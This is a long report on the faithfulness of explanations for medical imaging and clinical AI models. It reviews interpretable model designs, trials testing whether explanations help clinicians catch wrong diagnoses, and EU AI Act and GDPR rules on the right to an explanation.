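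The graphs give the exact number that each of a patient's values added to the log-odds. Caruana and colleagues read these numbers from a second model, which predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days from 3,956 features. One patient had a score of 0.93. The largest contributions were 0.31 for having had 40 inpatient visits and 0.30 for having had 19 of them in the past year. The six largest contributions add up to about 1.5, but the patient's log-odds were about 5.0 above the baseline, so a display of those six, though each is exact, leaves out more than two-thirds of the difference.

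Terms for pairs of features weaken the guarantee. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains that a feature's contribution can move between its own term and a pair term without changing any prediction. The toy chest X-ray classifier shows how. Here are two ways of writing the same model, applied to patient C, whose film has both an opacity and a marker:

| Term | First version | Second version |
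|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opacity | +0.60 | 0 |
| Marker | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Opacity and marker as a pair | −0.60 | 0 |
| **Model score** | **0.90** | **0.90** |

In the second version, the pair term adds 0.60 for an opacity without a marker, so both versions give every patient the same score. A doctor would see a large contribution from the opacity in one version and none in the other. Developers can remove this ambiguity with a procedure called purification, which fixes each term's share of the score. The ambiguity also affects the Explainable Boosting Machine, a later form of this model that *InterpretML* (2019) provides as software.

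A term's meaning also depends on which other features the model has. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), asthma would probably raise the predicted risk if the model also had a feature for how aggressively doctors treated each patient. The graph faithfully shows how the model uses asthma, but it doesn't show how asthma affects patients.

### Concept bottlenecks

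A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for findings that a doctor would recognise, such as an irregular pigment network on a mole. It then calculates the diagnosis from those scores. If the second step receives nothing else, the image can affect the diagnosis only through the scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see the new diagnosis.

*CoPA* (Dong, Lin and Yang, 2025) describes a model of this kind for skin lesions. The model compares the image with a written description of each possible value of a concept, such as "typical" or "atypical", and converts the similarities into confidences. The final step receives a blend of the descriptions' numerical codes, weighted by confidence.

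Dong and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis depended on the concepts by altering them by hand on Derm7pt, a collection of images labelled for seven clinical signs. The model's accuracy was 86% before any changes. It fell to 83.6% when they set the confidence in one correctly identified sign to zero, and to 82.8% when they did the same for two. Correcting one wrongly identified sign raised accuracy to 86.5%, and correcting two raised it to 87.1%.

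Dong and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on its concepts. The changes are in the right direction but small. The test set has about 124 images, so one image accounts for 0.8 percentage points, and correcting one sign increased the number of correct diagnoses by less than one on average. As in the tests of language models, the remaining signs may have supported the same diagnosis and opposite changes may have cancelled out, so the results are weak evidence about any one patient.

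Even a perfect result would cover only the step from concepts to diagnosis. An ordinary neural network still performs the step from image to concepts, and it can use a shortcut. Suppose a chest X-ray model gives patient C a high score for "opacity" because of the marker on her film. The film does contain an opacity, so the radiologist will agree with the score and have no reason to look further. The same error would be easy to see on patient B's film because his lungs are clear.

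A concept score can also leak information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a model scores opacities at 0.97 on films without a marker and 0.99 on films with one. A doctor would read both as "opacity present", but the final step could learn to treat them differently. Training can encourage this when it rewards the network for the right diagnosis as well as the right concepts, as CoPA's does. Setting a confidence to 0 or 1 overwrites these small differences, so the interventions can't show whether the differences carried extra information.

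### Prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a diagnosis by comparing the patient's scan with earlier cases. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for breast masses on mammograms. They argue that a bare probability of cancer is of little use here, because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 2%. Their model therefore classifies the edge of the mass before it estimates the risk. An edge can be circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with thin spikes, a sign of cancer). The calculation has four steps:

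1. A neural network converts the image into a grid of 14 × 14 cells, with 512 numbers in each cell.
2. The model measures the squared distance *d* between each cell and each stored prototype, which represents a patch of a training image.
3. It converts the distance into a similarity, s = log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)], where ε is a small constant. A distance of 1 gives about 0.69 and a distance of 9 gives about 0.11.
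4. It combines the similarities into a score for each type of edge, and combines those three scores into a score for cancer.

*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) describes a model whose final version has 11 prototypes. Each patient's score is guaranteed to come from the similarities between the patient's image and these prototypes. If the display shows a spiky edge beside a similar prototype, the model used that comparison to compute the score.

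The display cannot show why the model treated the two patches as similar. The model measured the distance between two lists of 512 numbers, and nobody has identified what those numbers represent. The lists may be close because both patches contain spikes, or because both have the same brightness or grain. Earlier layers may also have mixed in information from outside the patch, as they do in the networks that Grad-CAM explains.

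Barnett and colleagues found that the design does not prevent shortcuts. Their first attempt used an existing prototype network, ProtoPNet, which was accurate on the validation images but relied on medically irrelevant parts of them. The similarity maps helped reveal this. A radiologist then marked the relevant areas on 30 images, and the researchers penalised prototypes for responding anywhere else. The penalty moved the maps to the right places but could not show what the model was responding to there. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), uses prototypes of several sizes to capture finer details.

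### Patch-based classifiers

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, took a simpler approach to chest X-rays. They divide a film of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 square patches, and the same network scores each patch without access to the others. The model averages the patch scores and converts the average into a probability:

Z = (1/64) Σ zᵢ  probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of patch *i*. A patch with a score of 32 adds exactly 0.5 to the log-odds, whatever the rest of the film shows. The explanation is a map of the 64 scores, which includes evidence for and against the diagnosis. The model is additive, with patches as its features.

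This guarantee holds because the model rules out interactions between patches. The model therefore could not reproduce the toy classifier, in which an opacity makes no difference once a marker is present. A patch model that matched the toy classifier's scores for films with neither feature, only the opacity or only the marker would have to give patient C, whose film has both, about 0.995 instead of 0.90. Both features would then count towards her score, and the map would correctly show both.

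Wienholt and colleagues compared their maps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. The map's brightest point fell inside the outline 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on a standard network and 81.4% for a radiologist. They also measured the overlap between map and outline on a scale from 0 to 1. When missed findings and false alarms were included, their best map scored 0.069 and the best post hoc map 0.054. On correctly detected findings alone, the post hoc method Grad-CAM++ scored higher, at 0.238 against 0.168.

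These are measures of location, and Wienholt and colleagues warn that such measures do not establish faithfulness. The case for their map's faithfulness rests on the arithmetic, which strictly applies only to the coarse map of 64 squares. To get a smoother picture, the researchers shift the film several times and average the resulting maps, which brings in scores from inputs other than the original film.

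The patch scores locate the evidence but do not identify it. If a patch contains both a rib and the edge of an opacity, the map does not show which one raised the patch's score. A shortcut that affects the whole film, such as the contrast settings of one manufacturer's machines, would raise every patch's score a little and leave no bright spot. Local shortcuts are easier to see. In one film that the model wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the high-scoring patches lay along the chest tube. The three post hoc maps of the standard network also highlighted the tube, but less clearly.

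### Selecting the evidence before the diagnosis

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines scans with other patient data and selects its evidence before making a prediction. For iCTCF, a collection of COVID-19 cases, one network selects 30 of the 100 patches in a sheet of CT images and 20 of 81 clinical features. A second network uses this selection to predict whether the illness will be severe, and the selected items serve as the explanation.

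Yang and colleagues tested the image explanations by keeping only the marked regions and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. It fell 30.2% with SMILE, 36.4% with LIME and 48.1% with SHAP. On a glaucoma dataset, it fell 9.2%, 12.0% and 15.1%, respectively. SMILE's explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly.

The comparison favours SMILE in two ways. Yang and colleagues chose a measure that closely resembles SMILE's training task of predicting from a small selection. They also applied LIME and SHAP to a different model with the same image encoders but no selection step. That model had not learned to work with missing patches, so its confidence may have fallen because the masked scans were unfamiliar. Running LIME and SHAP on SMILE itself would have been a fairer test.

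In SMILE, removing the unselected patches changed the second network's confidence, which should not have happened if that network used only the selected patches. The first network may have selected different patches when given the masked scan, or the selection may have let through some information from the other patches.

The choice of patches could itself carry information, because the first network sees the whole scan. It might learn to choose patches near the top for severe cases and near the bottom for mild ones. The second network could then predict the outcome from the positions alone, and a doctor studying the contents of the patches would not see what the prediction was based on.

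### Do these designs cost accuracy?

The table compares several of these models with less interpretable ones. Higher scores are better throughout. Kappa measures agreement with the correct grade, and a kappa of 1 is perfect.

| Interpretable model | Task | Its result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with pairs | Death from pneumonia (AUC) | 0.858 | 0.849, boosted trees |
| Additive, with pairs | Readmission (AUC) | 0.7833 | 0.7835, boosted trees |
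| MedicalPatchNet | Ten chest X-ray findings (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.908, same network on whole films |
| MedicalPatchNet | All 14 labels (AUC) | 0.902 | 0.911, same network on whole films |
| SMILE | Glaucoma grade (kappa) | 0.724 | 0.701, same encoders without SMILE |
| SMILE | Alzheimer's disease (AUC) | 0.903 | 0.916, best rival |
| SMILE | Depression (AUC) | 0.735 | 0.822, best rival |

For patient records, the additive model lost almost no accuracy. The table omits the neural networks of the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues report that they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them level with the additive model. On another pneumonia dataset, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Choosing the wrong interpretable model can therefore reduce accuracy considerably, even if a better interpretable model exists.

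MedicalPatchNet provides the best-controlled evidence for scans, because the two models share the same network, training data and procedure. Dividing the film into patches barely reduced performance on the ten findings. It reduced performance slightly more on all 14 labels, where the share of positive cases detected fell from 79.8% to 76.3%. Wienholt and colleagues expect larger losses for conditions whose diagnosis requires combining information from distant parts of the film, such as congestion that appears in both the heart and the lungs.

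SMILE improved glaucoma grading, but on a dataset of only 100 patients. For depression, it had the highest accuracy (67.4%, against 63.6% for the next best) but a lower AUC than two other models. Dong and colleagues compared CoPA only with other concept models, which it mostly outperformed, so their study cannot show whether using concepts lowers accuracy.

Prototype networks have had mixed results. Barnett and colleagues' network classified the edges of breast masses as well as a black box trained on the same data. But when Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 14 chest X-ray labels with its standard settings, it did little better than chance. Better settings might have helped, but a hospital still could not assume that a design that works for mammograms will work for chest X-rays.

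All these figures come from researchers testing their own models. An average can also hide worse performance on the disease a hospital cares about. Pneumonia was the one finding on which MedicalPatchNet clearly did worse than the standard network. Larger patches improved its accuracy on pneumonia, but the largest size tested, 256 pixels across, divides a film into only four patches, so the map shows only which quarter of the film the evidence came from.

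## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis?

A faithful explanation should help a doctor accept scores that rest on signs of disease and reject scores that rest on something else, such as a marker printed on the film. This only works if doctors notice the bad reasons and respond by rejecting the score. Trials with clinicians provide little evidence that heatmaps help them do this. Written explanations did better in one large trial, but the trial did not test whether they were faithful.

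### What a trial has to compare

To measure the effect of an explanation, a trial needs a comparison group that sees the model's prediction without one. Otherwise, the effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effect of the prediction. The trial also needs to include cases where the model is wrong and report their results separately. Suppose a model is right about 80 patients in every 100, and an explanation makes doctors agree with it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. For every 100 patients, the doctors gain four correct diagnoses and lose at most one. Their accuracy goes up, although they have become no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

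Many studies lack one of these comparisons. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 lung images first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but seeing the same images a second time might have improved it even without heatmaps.

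A larger trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* did include wrong advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans, and the AI was wrong about 20% of them. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with accurate, annotated advice as with no AI. That figure combines the effect of the annotations with the effect of being given the right answer. The clinicians lost more accuracy by overruling correct advice than by following wrong advice. One reason may be that correct advice was four times as common.

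### A trial with deliberately biased models

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in JAMA that tested whether explanations could help clinicians recognize a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians came from 13 American states and read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

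For each patient, a model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray. Some models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be biased. One of these rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Accurate models raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover the loss, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

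A highlighted bone in a patient with suspected pneumonia should make clinicians doubt the model's diagnosis, but these clinicians may not have known what the problem was. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The heatmap could show that the model had responded to the bones, but not that thin bones are common in old age and that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. The researchers suggested that a description in words might work better.

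The participants were not radiologists, who might have found the heatmaps easier to interpret. The university's account also doesn't mention any test of the heatmaps against the models. The trial is therefore good evidence that clinicians can miss a visible warning, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an explanation that someone had verified and stated explicitly.

### Heatmaps compared with the prediction alone

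Clinical geneticists can sometimes recognise a genetic syndrome from a child's face. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) studied whether heatmaps helped them in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. Thirty-one geneticists looked at 18 photographs and chose one of five syndromes or "unaffected" for each. They then saw each photograph again with the AI's prediction and could change their answer. Eighteen geneticists saw only the prediction, while the other 13 also saw a heatmap and a score for how relevant the eyes, nose and mouth had been. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about one in three.

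| Change after seeing the AI's output | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The geneticists rated their confidence on a five-point scale. When the AI was wrong, those who saw heatmaps lost slightly more confidence than those who didn't, and Sümer and colleagues conclude that the explanations prompted them to evaluate the images critically. But accuracy still fell by about 21 percentage points in both groups. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

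A trial by Jin and colleagues (2024) produced a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and if every neurosurgeon read every scan, it amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. Of the changes that the heatmaps prompted, 31% were wrong.

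Other trials in the review also found little benefit. Heatmaps did not improve the accuracy of 16 readers in an orthopaedic study. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, the researchers added explanations in stages, first the AI's confidence and then maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand, and their diagnoses became less accurate.

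Ud Din and colleagues also discuss two experiments that they left out of their main analysis because people, not an AI, had designed the explanations. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In the other, which tracked eye movements, physicians looked at the explanation no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

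### Why the ratings look better than the results

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and found 51 in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. Most of the explanations were heatmaps or other attributions. The table shows how often studies that directly measured an outcome reported a favourable result for it.

| Outcome | Studies | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
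| Clinicians found the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians understood it | 33 | 76% |
| It increased trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| It improved diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| It made decisions safer, for example when the AI was wrong | 6 | 33% |

The 68% for diagnostic decisions includes studies that compared AI with explanations to no AI at all, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the trials above. The review's favourable results include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

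Only six studies directly tested safety, and just two found a benefit. In another, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, and according to the review, they did so even when its answers were deliberately wrong. In a study with six clinicians, explanations increased confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

Favourable ratings are also poor evidence because clinicians may misjudge what they have understood. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists were tested on six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them. Clinicians also rate how plausible an explanation looks rather than how faithful it is to the model. Ten radiologists gave low marks to heatmaps for prostate MRI because the maps located the lesions badly. As with the maps of brain tumours and chest X-rays, the map could be faulty, or it could accurately show that the model was relying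 on the wrong part of the image.

The evidence behind all these percentages is weak. About two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight of the 51 to have a low risk of bias, and none measured what happened to patients. Some of the review's summaries also need checking against the original studies. For example, Ud Din and colleagues write that the geneticists were highly satisfied with the heatmaps, but Sümer and colleagues report that the geneticists valued the predictions and were sceptical of the explanations.

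Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that name medical concepts or use examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images. In the strongest study of counterfactuals, the 118 participants preferred them to LIME and another attribution method. But these participants had no medical expertise, although the review includes them in its total of 861 clinicians. The study also measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction, not their diagnoses.

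Two smaller studies by Cabitza and colleagues did measure accuracy. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think these designs work because they make doctors compare alternatives. If so, the arguments and cases might help just as much even if the model had not used them to make its prediction.

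### A trial of written reasons

The largest trial of written explanations for radiologists comes from LMU Munich. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists and gave each of them 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists wrote their diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw different kinds of output from the language model GPT-4:

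- a short answer, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a brief justification for each;
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. The 7.2-point difference is the relevant measure of the explanation's effect, since both groups had GPT-4's help.

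Part of this advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed about 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave a short answer, and each case is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the reasons were correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or equally wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help could have made the most difference.

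Spitzer and colleagues think that GPT-4's step-by-step reasons helped radiologists recognise when it was wrong. The results support this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with a list of diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was correct. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons. But they followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when GPT-4 gave only a short answer, so the step-by-step reasons did not help them catch more errors than a diagnosis alone.

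Mistakes in the reasoning also had little effect. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasons were correct and 94% of the time if they were not. The radiologists may have overlooked the mistakes, or noticed them and agreed with the diagnosis on other grounds.

The trial assessed whether the reasons were medically correct, but not whether they were faithful. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a model's explanations can misrepresent how it reached a decision, as the tests of written rationales have shown. Their results are evidence that written reasons can help a radiologist check a claim against the scan, but not that those reasons produced the diagnosis.

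### Checking the claim and checking the model

Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the trial's researchers, says in LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen* that a good AI answer is both correct and checkable. A doctor can check whether the evidence an AI cites is present, and whether the AI based its answer on that evidence. Suppose an AI writes that patient C has pneumonia because there is an opacity in her right lung. A radiologist who finds the opacity on the film has confirmed that it is there, but the model's score may still have come from the marker in the corner.

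Often a doctor only needs to check the finding that the AI points out, such as an opacity on an X-ray. If the opacity is real and would justify the diagnosis by itself, it doesn't matter how the AI detected it. This works when the finding is visible, the doctor is qualified to judge it, and she bases her decision on the finding rather than the AI's score.

An explanation can point her to a real finding and still mislead her about how much support it has, if she counts the score as a second opinion on that finding. Suppose the opacity is faint, and from her own reading she puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. If she thinks the score of 0.90 is the model's assessment of that opacity, she has reason to raise her estimate. But the toy classifier gives 0.90 to every film with a marker, whatever the lungs look like. She can infer from the score only that the film came from a portable machine, which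 she already knew, so her estimate should stay at 50%.

An explanation that points to something medically irrelevant is also a poor reason to reject a score. In the earlier example of a heatmap that fell on a patient's shoulder, the doctor correctly saw that a shoulder is no evidence of pneumonia, but should not have discarded the score because of it. The clinicians in the JAMA trial would have needed to know that the heatmaps were faithful before using them to reject the biased models.

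Doctors can't check some claims at the bedside. A doctor can confirm that a patient's creatinine is high, but not that it should add 0.08 to his risk of dying within a month. If she accepts that number, she is relying entirely on the model and the explanation method. She also can't check whether the model will be reliable for her next patient. A real opacity on patient C's film is no evidence that the model is reliable for patient B, who has clear lungs and the same score.

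### Has anyone varied faithfulness alone?

To find out whether faithfulness itself helps clinicians, researchers would have to keep the prediction the same and change only how accurately the explanation describes the model. None of the trials above did this. The closest attempt is a study of treatment rather than diagnosis. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

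In the main study, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.18 without AI to 7.79 with the AI's dose and 8.49 with the dose and an explanation.

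For ten cases, He and colleagues left the AI's dose unchanged but shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that each factor was shown with another factor's contribution. The benefit of the AI shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. This is evidence that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation, and not only to having one.

The comparison with shuffled explanations doesn't show that faithfulness itself mattered, because shuffling also made the explanations medically absurd, and experts had checked that no plausible items remained. The measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading nonsense could lower the score without choosing a worse dose.

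The original explanations may not have been faithful either. He et al. started with a method related to SHAP, then added penalties that pushed the attributions towards medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin had been halved the day before and his blood glucose had risen. According to the first version of the explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. He et al. called that wrong, because a doctor would raise the dose, and in the revised version the combination raised it. The AI that calculated the dose had not changed. If the AI really had lowered the dose in response to the combination, the first version was faithful and the correction hid a fault. Specialists rated 52.5% of the items as fully correct before the revisions and 74.3% afterwards, but they judged them against medical knowledge, not against what the AI did.

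A fair test of whether faithfulness helps would compare two explanations that look equally reasonable to a doctor. For example, researchers could choose patients with two abnormal blood results, either of which could justify the diagnosis, and change each result in turn to find cases where the model's score depends on only one of them. They could then enter that result with a typing error and show half of the doctors an explanation that names it and the other half an explanation that names the other result. If faithfulness helps, the first group should find the error more often, because their explanation would direct them to the number that produced the score.

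## What do the law and medical regulators require?

European and American rules sometimes entitle a doctor or a patient to an explanation, but none of the rules below includes a test of whether the explanation is faithful. The closest is a 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court, which lets people demand to know what procedure a company "actually applied" to their data.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What it covers | Status |
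|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital | The system | From August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The clinician overseeing the system | The system, and how to interpret its outputs | From August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The patient | The individual decision | Since August 2026, for listed uses only |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The patient | The individual automated decision | In force |
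| US device law, section 520(o) | The clinician | The system and the individual recommendation | In force, as a condition for avoiding device regulation |
| Transparency principles of 2024 | Clinicians, patients and others | The system, and reasons for outputs when available | Voluntary |

### Diagnostic software under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. Those laws include the ones on medical devices and on laboratory tests of samples such as blood. AI can also be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III lists these uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

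The EU AI Act classifies most diagnostic software as high-risk because it is a medical device. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that companies had questioned whether the Act should apply to devices that already had their own regulations, and that a political agreement in May 2026 settled that it does. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems the same month.

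The agreement became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A developer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore install a chest X-ray classifier in 2030 that has never had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to those devices.

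### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Article 13 mainly requires information about the system. The developer must design the system so that a hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that include its purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe any ability the system has to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require developers to provide such explanations.

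The information in the instructions must be correct. If they state that a heatmap shows what produced the score, and tests show it doesn't, the developer has arguably broken this rule. But Article 13 doesn't specify such tests. A general statement about the heatmaps could also be accurate even if the heatmap for one patient is wrong.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

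Article 14 does not seem to require that clinicians get reasons for each score, though this is debatable. It requires that they be able to interpret and override scores, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". Doctors already interpret blood tests without knowing why the machine gave each result, as long as they know what the number means and how often it is wrong. On the other hand, a doctor who doesn't know whether a score of 0.90 came from an opacity or from a printed marker can hardly decide when to override it.

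Even on that reading, an unfaithful explanation makes it harder for the doctor to interpret the score correctly. Article 14 therefore gives hospitals a reason not to show unfaithful explanations, even if it doesn't require faithful ones.

### Which patients can use Article 86?

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

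The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic products. Annex III includes software for triaging emergency patients, for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and for assessing risk in health insurance. Only triage is close to diagnosis. The right does not cover a classifier that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

Patient B has clear lungs but scores 0.90 because of the marker on his film. Article 86 gives him no right to an explanation if a radiologist sees the score and wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, but it may if a triage system uses the score to decide how long he waits in the emergency department. A triage system can also be a medical device, in which case the European Union's Omnibus requires its developer to follow the assessment procedure for devices. The system stays on the Annex III list, so Article 86 should still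 apply.

The date when the right begins is less clear. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone that date, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A patient could argue that her hospital's triage software is already on the list in Annex III, and the hospital could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The hospital's case looks stronger for software it already uses, because the exemption for older systems protects the organisations that use them as well as their developers.

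What the explanation must contain is also open to interpretation. The article refers to the main elements of the *decision*, which the hospital makes, not to the reasons for the model's score. A hospital could truthfully tell patient B that a nurse moved him up the queue because the software suggested pneumonia, without mentioning the marker.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes the more demanding view that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that view, a false reason should not be enough, because the patient would challenge the wrong thing. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, stresses how narrow the right is, since it applies only in the Annex III areas and only where the person has no right to an explanation under EU data protection law. The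 two views are compatible because BEUC's is about the quality of an explanation and AlgoSoc's is about who can get one.

### The GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions that the law authorises and explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

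Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have long disagreed about what this means. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it covers only how a system works in general, because the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in the GDPR's non-binding preamble. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information must be meaningful to the person concerned, so she must get enough of it to use her rights.

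The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the question in favour of the second view. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this was false, since the score contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

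The woman had probably received an unfaithful explanation, in the sense used in this report. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, and that it must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If Dun & Bradstreet had made a different, "actual" assessment, it had to explain how it reached that result, and a reasonable-sounding description of some other calculation would not be enough.

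The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual could be enough, meaning an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Suppose a hospital automatically sends an alert for any score above 0.80. Patient C, whose film shows both an opacity and a marker, scores 0.90. The hospital could tell her that without the marker she would have scored 0.70 and it would not have sent an alert, which she could not learn from her SHAP values.

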